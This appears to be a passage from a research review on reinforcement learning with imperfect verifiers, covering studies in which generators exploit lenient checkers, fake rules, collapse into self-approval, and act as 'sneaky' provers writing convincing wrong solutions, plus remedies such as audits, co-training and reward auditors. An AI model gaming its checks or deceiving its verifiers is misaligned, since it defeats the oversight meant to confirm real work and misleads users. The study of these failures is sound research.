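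It is also unclear why fine-tuning made exploitation more likely. Before fine-tuning, up to 26% of the attacks in the direct tests succeeded against the verifier, but the generator never exploited it. Huang and colleagues think the generator was too weak to find those flaws. But the same generator found similar flaws in the fine-tuned version, so chance or differences in the prompts may have contributed.

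### Passing a logic check without finding the rule

A checker without a language model can also be exploited if it tests something easier than the intended task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker tested only whether the model's output gave the right direction for each train in the problem.

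Some models listed the direction of each train instead of finding a rule. A few disguised the list as a rule that named particular cars. The checker accepted both, although neither could be used to predict the direction of a new train.

To catch models that list names instead of finding a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had been trained with RLVR, produced hundreds of these shortcuts, while GPT-4 models and Ministral, which had not, produced none. The harder half of the problems accounted for 458 shortcuts and the easier half for 40. When a small GPT-5 model had more time to reason, its count rose from zero to 32 and then to 84.

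Those models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. In the copy trained with the original checker, a gap opened between the reward and the result after renaming. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gap began at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcut, at least on this kind of puzzle.

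### Can a test of the verifier predict the damage?

Huang and colleagues' result means that a verifier's accuracy on fixed data can be a poor guide to what happens in training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for a better guide. They needed a task where a program could calculate the true reward for every output, including its explanation.

The study uses access rules, which allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and the user's role. The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to examine them all. The generator must explain a decision by naming the features responsible. The true reward mainly combines precision (the share of named features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal set of reasons that the explanation names).

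Suppose three features determine a decision and the generator names eight, including those three. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision would give this answer full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues degraded the exact check in seven ways, some at several strengths. They trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against each version for 150 steps, using the exact check to record the true reward. They had also measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The generator's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

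| Reward used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the named features sufficient? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Is the allow-or-block decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
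| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated set of access rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies the named features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The generator exploited the two verifiers that ignored precision by naming more and more features. Under the sufficiency test, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. When only the decision was rewarded, the generator almost always got it right, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the rewards in a group were equal and the generator learned nothing. The last three verifiers made mistakes but usually ranked explanations correctly, and did little or no harm.

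Misreading 15% of features did about as much damage as the exploitable errors. With ten features, about 80% of explanations have at least one feature misread. The size of the error also depends on which features are in the explanation, so it isn't random in Egashira and colleagues' sense, and the result need not contradict the finding that random errors mostly slow learning.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact check:

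damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. For verifiers that score explanations too high, β was 1.81, and for those that score them too low, it was 0.77. When the verifier checks only the decision, s is 0.504 and u is 13/150, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.08. The actual loss was 0.16.

This formula was fitted after the results were known, and its constants did not replicate in a second implementation, where β was 0.57 and 0.18. The sufficiency test still did harm in all ten replication runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The audit seems useful for ranking verifiers and spotting those that are too lenient, but not for forecasting how much a generator will lose.

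An overall score can also hide the damage. On real access policies, the generator trained on the sufficiency test still named nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of all the versions tested, but its high recall gave it the highest F1 score.

### Is a noisy reward good enough?

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting accounts of RLVR with false positives. In one, training is robust to these errors, and any reward hacking comes from behaviors the model already had. In the other, training makes the hacking worse.

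In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a generator on programming problems and added random errors to the test results. Its reward on unit tests peaked at 0.892 when the false positive and false negative rates were both 5%, and at 0.869 when both were 30%, which supports the view that training is robust to verifier errors. But the reward still peaked at 0.781 when both rates were 50%, where the verdicts carry no information about correctness, so much of the 0.892 seems not to depend on the verdicts. Peak rewards also don't show whether the reward later declined.

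Real verifiers can give poor results. In the same experiments, Gupta and Joshi report that the best result was only 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter language model supplied the reward, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter model. The smaller verifier's result is even lower than the 0.781 from uninformative verdicts, though the runs may not be directly comparable.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute an earlier finding that a mathematics model trained only on wrong answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. The wrong keys were model answers that had been marked incorrect, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of them were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the original checker had missed an equivalent form. After they removed these, a model trained on the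 remaining wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH500 than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by distinguishing the kinds of error they studied. One side reversed rewards at random, while the other used wrong answers that the generator already tended to give as the answer key. Unlike random errors, a wrong key consistently favours one mistake over the correct answer.

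The distinction explains why some remedies fail, but it doesn't fully explain the dispute, because the losses at similar error rates are close. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH500 score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points. Using wrong answer keys for half of the problems lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by a little over 3 points. With 10% wrong keys, the average loss was 1.5 points. The models and training methods differ, but the dispute seems to be partly about whether to call similar results "good enough" or "destructive".

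Wrong keys also did more harm when they were unrelated to the generator's usual answers. Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended up 7 to 28 points worse than before training. The generator would rarely match such a key, but they sampled 16 solutions per problem, and if only one of the 16 matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87. Rare rewards for arbitrary guesses could therefore dominate the training, though Zhu and Kang didn't test this explanation.

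Real annotation errors can lower a model's score more than the artificial ones. The database-query problems mentioned earlier, 62% of which had faulty answers, come from Zhu and Kang's study. Five models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the original answers than when trained on corrected ones.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, make a different claim about medical, legal and financial tasks that no program can check. A language model scores each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and that score is the reward. They trained generators with up to 12 judges, then evaluated the generators with three more expensive models.

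Generators trained with an inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, had final scores averaging 1 point below those trained with the best judge tested in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing its results, and never trained a generator with an expensive judge to see whether it would do better. The cheapest option they considered fell 6 points short on one medical test.

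Plesner and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence that a judge's error rate isn't enough to predict its effect on the model it trains. On hard medical tasks, Gemma and the much smaller Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive models about equally well, each with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best generators, but when Qwen3 8B judged a copy of itself, the copy ended up scoring lower than it had before training. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the drop is consistent with the copy learning to exploit an error in the judge.

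In the experiments with random reversals or wrong answer keys, no single trick earned a reward on every problem. Such tricks did exist in Egashira and colleagues' runs, where generators lost between 16 and 92 points. The kind of error therefore matters most when the errors are neither random reversals nor wrong answer keys.

### What do the remedies achieve, and what do they cost?

Hybrid checking mainly corrects false negatives. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. Hybrid checking offers little protection against exploitation, because any answer the rules reject still goes to the language model. Their exploited verifier was the second stage of a hybrid.

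Another approach is to adjust the training updates for the checker's error rates. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) that estimates the false negative rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. When a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that a version of the method did not help with their wrong answer keys, and that only correcting the keys did.

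If an exact check takes too many resources to run at every training step, a developer can run it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues ran one every tenth step, which was enough for most of the stalled runs to make slow progress instead. With the worst trigger, they had to run it every second step to prevent collapse.

Even then, the generator usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct work, so the imperfect checker accepted everything. From then on, the generator learned only from the steps that used the exact checker. A developer who uses this remedy saves on checking but runs many training steps that achieve nothing.

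Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some outside information about correctness is unavoidable. Imagine two tasks with the same verifier. In one, everything it accepts is correct, and in the other, some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the generator changes in the same way and the training records look identical. No program that relies only on those records can tell which task it is looking at. (A person who notices that an accepted answer is gibberish is using outside information.)

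Their remedy is to audit a sample of accepted responses, using a more reliable source to label each one right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, c the probability of a correct response, and h the probability of an accepted error. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, then

p = c + h.

Ordinary training raises p, the probability that an output passes the verifier, without regard to how p divides between correct outputs (c) and incorrect ones (h). Moya and colleagues add a correction that lowers the probability of the errors found in audits. Before applying it, they remove the part that would change p, so any reduction it makes in h raises c by the same amount.

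In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that would pass this check but was otherwise wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Adding audits of every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

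Each training step in Huang and colleagues' experiment used 8,192 solutions, so if the verifier accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would take about 1,000 audits per step. People could not do that for hundreds of steps, so the audits would have to come from a slower program or a stronger model. Moya and colleagues' task also had one obvious shortcut, so the audited errors were much like those the audits missed. A generator that exploits its verifier in several unrelated ways would probably need more audits, because correcting one exploit may not correct the others.

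## Does retraining the verifier against the model it judges make it harder to fool?

A frozen verifier makes the same mistakes throughout a training run, so the generator has the whole run to find them. That is how the reward in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment could reach 0.940 while the explanations got worse. In co-training, the developer instead keeps labeling the generator's newest solutions with a checker and updating the verifier on them.

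Suppose a verifier's training data include 100 solutions that end with a claim that the answer was checked successfully, and 90 of them are correct. The best-fitting score for these solutions is 0.9. A generator rewarded by this verifier will learn to add the claim to every solution, until perhaps only 30 in 100 solutions with the claim are correct. A frozen verifier still scores them at about 0.9. If the developer adds 100 of the new solutions to the training data and retrains the verifier, the best-fitting score falls to 120/200, or 0.6. Training on the new solutions alone would lower it to 0.3, but the verifier might then lose its ability to detect tricks from earlier in training.

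This correction has to come from outside the two models, because neither the verifier's scores nor the generator's high rewards reveal that the verifier is being fooled. The answer key labels a wrong answer "wrong" however persuasive the solution is, so each new deception becomes an example the verifier can be trained to reject. Moya and colleagues proved that some such outside information is necessary. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier without a key, using labels from a majority vote among the generator's answers, so a mistake that most of the answers share is at first labeled "right".

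The answer key catches only wrong final answers, though. If a generator learns to reach the correct answer, 6, by wrongly dividing 48 cookies among 8 people, each new example gets the label "right", and retraining makes the verifier more confident in the bad reasoning.

### A game with a helpful and a sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a training method around this idea to make solutions easy to check, or "legible", using models from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a model only for right answers to grade school problems, its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways within one response. Later in training its writing became largely unintelligible.

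Their game has a large generator, called the prover, and a smaller verifier. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover is meant to write incorrect solutions that it accepts. The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means that no prover from the same family of models can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution.

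Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K, then trained the prover on one half of the training problems and the verifier on the other. Each round starts by training a fresh copy of the initial verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the initial prover then trains against this verifier, which stays frozen for the rest of the round.

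The verifier trains on pairs, much as in the pairwise method described earlier. For one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, it minimises

−log σ(V_right − V_wrong) + λV²,

where V is the verifier's score. The first part pushes the right solution's score above the wrong one's. The second part applies to each solution and keeps scores near zero, because the first part would be just as small if every score for a problem rose by 100.

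The prover's reward starts from the verifier's score minus the average score in the batch. A solution at or below the average earns −1 in either role. A solution above the average earns its score if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. The table applies these rules to four invented scores.

| Final answer | Score relative to the average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
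|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +2.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Right | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Right | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The sneaky prover is penalized less for a correct solution that is slightly convincing than for a wrong one that is unconvincing. A stricter rule worked worse, even though this seems like a flaw. The stricter rule gave the verifier's score to any solution that fit the prover's role and a fixed penalty to any other, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed did not rise consistently from round to round.

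Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule made the two provers' styles diverge too quickly. Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so even when the labels are accurate, a verifier can predict them by recognising which prover's style a solution has, without checking any mathematics. Kirchner's team trained a very small classifier to tell the two provers apart. With the rule in the table, it succeeded almost perfectly at the end of the first round and did little better than chance in the last. With the stricter rule, the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout.

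### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In the theorem, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, and the provers then respond as well as they can. Soundness holds at equilibrium because if the verifier gave a wrong solution any credit, the sneaky prover would submit it, and the verifier would have done better to score it at zero.

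The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution and always find the best one for their role, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. It also requires that a solution that fits the prover's role always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, a condition the reward in the table violates. Finally, it assumes that the verifier's loss is zero at the equilibrium, so a verifier that scores both provers' solutions perfectly must be available. This last assumption is strong, because a developer is trying to find out whether a small verifier can judge a large prover's work.

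Real language models satisfy these conditions only loosely, and alternating rounds of training are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The theorem is a reason to think that the game rewards the right thing, but experiments are needed to show whether the training works.

### Later verifiers took longer to fool

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers that had only the sneaky role, or no role, and counting the training steps until each attack succeeded. They ran three kinds of attack on verifiers of several sizes from five rounds (0 to 4). The attacks generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds.

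Larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth the prover's size, measured by the computation used in pretraining. A verifier one thousandth the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

The pattern did not hold for the smallest and largest verifiers. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover trained with it wrote solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions at only one verifier size, so better settings might have helped the others.

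The successful deceptions changed too. One sneaky solution from round 0 contains the claims that 45 + 90 is 110, that 3 × 60 is 150 and that 150 − 110 is 33. By round 3, a sneaky solution could contain a single slip. Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint and share the cost, and a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Everything else follows correctly. (Not every late deception was so subtle. Another one from round 3 gives November 11 days.)

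In another measurement, Kirchner and colleagues gave each round's verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions written by that round's helpful prover. Later verifiers picked a right solution more often. This result is harder to interpret because the solutions also changed between rounds and may have become easier to judge.

### Can people check the solutions as well?

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end they did as well as on the initial model's solutions, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for right answers.

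The matching claim about deception has weaker support. According to the paper's abstract, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the course of training. This finding comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning would have improved people's judgments in the later rounds, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could.

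Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, while the model trained only for right answers solved about 80%, according to figures that Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, take from the 2024 experiment. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think part of it may come from using the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it, and they suggest having a second model write the explanation.

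### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver to give right answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each of the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. A sneaky translator argued for a wrong answer, and was given the answer key so that it knew which answer to avoid. As before, the verifier learned from labelled solutions by both translators.

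On 1,024 grade school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the faithful translator got 56.9%. The same models got 22.3% right in a version of the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it was almost guaranteed to avoid the loss of accuracy.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. In the ordinary game, Kim and Lee's prover lost more than half the available accuracy, while Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost about a quarter. Kim and Lee say their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss.

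It is also unclear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test them on people, though they observed that the text became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. This suggests that the verifier became harder to fool, but the experiment ended after the second round. The translator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier 1.5 billion, and both models were already old in 2026.

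A more basic problem arises when the solver is wrong, which happened on 43% of the test problems. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, the faithful translator then gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer convincing, so both translators are trying to fool the verifier. In their experiment, a convincing translation of a wrong answer loses at most about 1.7 points by their formula, while an unconvincing one loses 2. The translator therefore has little reason to expose the solver's mistake, and only the verifier can catch it before it reaches the user.

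### What corrects the verifier in other schemes?

*RL Tango* (2025) uses the answer key to label solutions for the verifier and to set most of the generator's reward. The verifier writes a judgement of each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. It gets a reward when the verdict matches the key and a bonus for following the required format. The generator gets a reward for a right answer and a smaller one for steps the verifier marks correct. The verifier gets one update for every three generator updates.

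The verifier can still collapse into rejecting everything. In *RL Tango*, this soon happened without a correction, because most solutions early in training were wrong. The correction gives more weight to whichever kind of solution is rarer, correct or incorrect. With it, a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained with the same number of updates on the answer key alone. The higher score also required training and running a second model.

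Training checks only the verifier's final verdict against the answer key, so its explanation can still be wrong. In one example from the paper, the generator counts 1,000 whole numbers that satisfy a condition, and the verifier correctly rejects the solution. But the verifier's explanation gives the count as 899 instead of 901, because it wrongly leaves out 1 and 100.

*RL Tango* also argues that a verifier which writes out its judgements is harder to exploit, because sampling makes its rewards partly random. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, however, written reasoning seemed to make verifiers easier to mislead. *RL Tango* reports no attacks on its verifier, so it doesn't settle the question. Misleading the verifier would also have added little to the generator's reward, because the weight on the verifier's judgements started at 0.1 and shrank to 0.001.

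*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a verifier that reads the reference answer. At each step, the method takes a solution by the generator that a rule-based checker accepts, has another language model corrupt it into a wrong one, and trains the verifier to score the original above the corrupted version. It doesn't use solutions that the checker rejects, because the checker accepted only 63% of correct solutions in the paper's test. As a result, the verifier never trains on the generator's own wrong solutions that fool it, so it learns to catch a new trick only if the corrupted solutions happen to resemble it. The paper reports less reward hacking, but a gain of only 0.54% in one small model's average accuracy.

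### When one model does both jobs

The risk changes when the same model is both generator and verifier. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". Another model turns the instructions into a checklist beforehand. The model being trained then judges its own response against each item, and its reward depends on how many it approves. It can raise this reward by writing better responses or by saying "Yes" more often, and training does not distinguish between the two.

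The table shows what happened with different judges. The scores come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate model with 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.2% |
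| A separate model with 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0% |
| A rule-based checker | 500 | 88.9% |

Without safeguards, the model drifted towards approving everything, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse. They added three safeguards. First, the model also trains as a judge on examples whose correct verdicts are known. Second, it trains on its own recent responses, labelled by its most confident verdicts. Third, a penalty lowers the rate of "Yes" votes on responses that failed part of the checklist. Only the examples with known verdicts bring in information from outside the model.

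All of Dash and colleagues' safeguarded runs include those examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels contribute on their own. These runs also lasted 100 steps, while the collapse was worst after 400, so the safeguards might only delay it. The two separate judges never trained during the experiment yet produced much better generators, so the quality of the judge mattered more here than keeping it up to date.

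A shared model can also fail in the opposite direction, by writing bad answers that are easy to judge. In *V1*, one model both writes and compares programs, and tests supply the labels for both jobs. If the model also trained on comparisons between two wrong programs, it could earn easy rewards as a verifier by writing empty programs and correctly scoring them near zero.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the verifier's score out of the generator's reward. The verifier points out errors in a solution, the generator revises it, and the reward depends on whether the final version matches the answer key. If the generator fools the verifier into accepting a wrong solution, the exchange ends early and the generator gets no reward. The verifier can therefore stay frozen while the generator learns.

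Wu and Raghunathan train the verifier, which doesn't see the reference solution, to give the same feedback as a copy of itself that does and so finds errors much more easily. The verifier also earns a reward for verdicts that match the answer key. They then used the verifier to train an 8-billion-parameter generator that more steps of ordinary RLVR no longer improved. The share of hard problems the generator solved on its first attempt, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

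Wu and Raghunathan describe that comparison as using both equal compute and an equal number of steps. Those are probably not the same, because a step with several revisions produces more text. The trained verifier also accounts for only a small part of the improvement in first attempts, and most of it seems to come from practice in revising. Across the hard and hardest problems together, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work without that training.

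### Is it the retraining, or just more training?

A fair test of co-training needs a frozen verifier that has had as much training as the retrained one, but on a fixed set of solutions. Most comparisons lack this control. A small experiment in *RL Tango* trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to join the last letters of a list of words. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and ended up worse than one trained on the answer key alone. The generator did best with a co-trained verifier. But the frozen verifier had only a few dozen steps of training, mainly to learn the output format. The result shows that a poor verifier misleads a generator, but a well-trained frozen verifier might have done much better.

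The same experiment includes a verifier trained on solutions from a fixed generator. Its accuracy soon levelled off, while the co-trained verifier kept improving. This is closer to a fair test, but each verifier judged its own generator's solutions, so the two were tested on different solutions.

Two experiments without an answer key have the same weakness, because both compare a verifier that trains on the task with one that doesn't. In Pan and colleagues' work, freezing the verifier lowered the generator's final accuracy on MATH500 from 71.9% to 64.6%. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved, while a co-trained verifier's fell.

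Kirchner and colleagues' training rounds come closest to isolating the effect of retraining. Every verifier of a given size is trained for the same amount of time on the same number of solutions per problem, so only the source of the solutions changes. The round 0 verifier is in effect a fully trained frozen verifier, and those from later rounds generally took longer to fool. Even for the verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, an attack could find a weakness in round 0, so extra size did not make retraining unnecessary.

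The total compute is not equal, because each additional round requires training another prover. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the same compute, spent collecting harder wrong solutions in the ordinary way, would have made the first verifier as robust. Every verifier was also frozen during the attack, so the step counts measure how long it lasts before someone has to retrain it. A longer attack might still have succeeded.

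### Attacks unlike those in training

Some of the robustness that verifiers gained in the prover-verifier game carried over to new attacks. Verifiers trained with the rule in the table also became harder to exploit for provers with the stricter rule and for provers rewarded only with the verifier's score.

The transfer was less reliable in the other direction, from ordinary reward hacking to deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no assigned role to maximise the verifier's score, until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right. They then trained the verifier on those solutions with their correct labels. Over several rounds, the verifier generally took longer to exploit in the same way, but its resistance to sneaky provers improved only in some cases. Training against a deliberately deceptive prover may therefore prepare a verifier better than training against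 ordinary reward hacking.

All of these attacks trained the same initial prover with reinforcement learning on the same kind of grade school problem. None searched directly for strings of tokens that raise the score. Tiwari and colleagues did, and a verifier that withstood their search still failed when a generator was trained against it.

A verifier can also look robust because the attack is weak. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions over up to 12 exchanges. The verifier, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5 with no special training for the task, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet's prompt also identified the verifier as a smaller model and included instructions to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18. These rates are low, but Sonnet was only following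 a prompt and, unlike a generator in reinforcement learning, did not learn from its failures.

Some evidence of broader transfer comes from reward models for general chat, where no program supplies the labels. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on adversarial examples before using them to train generators. These generators drifted less from the original model than those trained with the ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge preferred their responses. The judge could share some of the reward models' weaknesses, so its preference is weaker evidence than a check against an answer key.

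In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train a second model, the auditor, to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. A "hacker" model supplies the examples by searching for weaknesses. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses while another generator trains. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, which suggests that different exploits produce similar activity in the reward model. But exploitation also spread across domains, as a hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for flattery.

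## How many kinds of work have an automatic check?

Co-training needs a checker that can label new solutions throughout training. A program can easily do this for Beth's cookie problem, which has the answer 6, but if Beth asks for a cookie recipe that her guests will enjoy, no program can label the reply.

### What a program needs

A program can label a piece of work if it has one of these:

- a short answer that somebody already knows
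- a specification that a computer can run, such as a set of tests or the rules of a puzzle
- a formal statement that means the same as the task

The table sorts some kinds of work by what a program could use.

| Work | What a program can use | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics with a numerical answer | The stored answer | The reasoning |
| Programming problems | Tests | Inputs that no test covers |
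| Verified software | A formal specification | Whether the specification describes what users need |
| Puzzles such as sudoku | The rules, written as code | Very little |
| Instructions about exact format, such as "write three bullet points" | Code that counts and searches | Whether the text is any good |
| Science questions | The stored answer, if it is short | Explanations and longer answers |
| Essays | Limits on length and format | Almost everything a reader cares about |
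| Research proposals | Nothing, until someone does the research | Whether the idea is worth pursuing |

Whether a task has an automatic check often depends less on its subject than on how it is posed. In the same competition, a problem that asks for a number has an answer key, but one that asks for a proof does not. A program can check whether a simulated robot has put a cup on a shelf, because the simulator records where the cup is. *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 robot verifiers by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), explains why real robots are harder to check. Sensors give an imperfect picture of the result, success is often a matter of degree, each physical trial takes time, and one wrong move can damage the hardware before the result is checked.

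Verified software is the clearest example of work with a formal statement. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification. In one of their examples, a program looks for a value x in a list and returns a position i. The specification has three clauses:

1. i is between 0 and the length of the list.
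2. If i is less than the length of the list, the item at position i is x.
3. No item before position i is x.

A program that satisfies all three clauses returns the first position of x, or the length of the list if x isn't there. If the person who wrote the specification forgot clause 3, a program that always returns the length of the list, without reading any items, would satisfy the other two clauses, and its proof would be valid.

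A generator could also delete the clause. Ma and colleagues prevent this by comparing the submitted specification with the original and scoring any altered version below a partial proof that leaves the specification unchanged. After training, the share of test tasks for which their agent produced verified programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications. On SWE-Proof, which pairs real software issues with simplified programs that capture the required behaviour, it rose from 56.3% to 100%.

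That 100% depends on someone supplying the specifications, which have a median length of 117 lines in SWE-Proof and 16 in DafnyBench. When the agent also had to repair the real project, its repair passed the project's own tests on only 72.5% of issues. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second task was harder, but a proof about a simplified program doesn't guarantee a working repair.

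Research proposals have no comparable automatic check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Each training label for such a task would take an expert's time.

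### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

A check may also cover only part of a task. Tests show whether a patch behaves correctly on certain inputs, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows their conventions and comes with documentation.

METR has compared the two standards twice. In the earlier comparison, METR (2025) gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's patches passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

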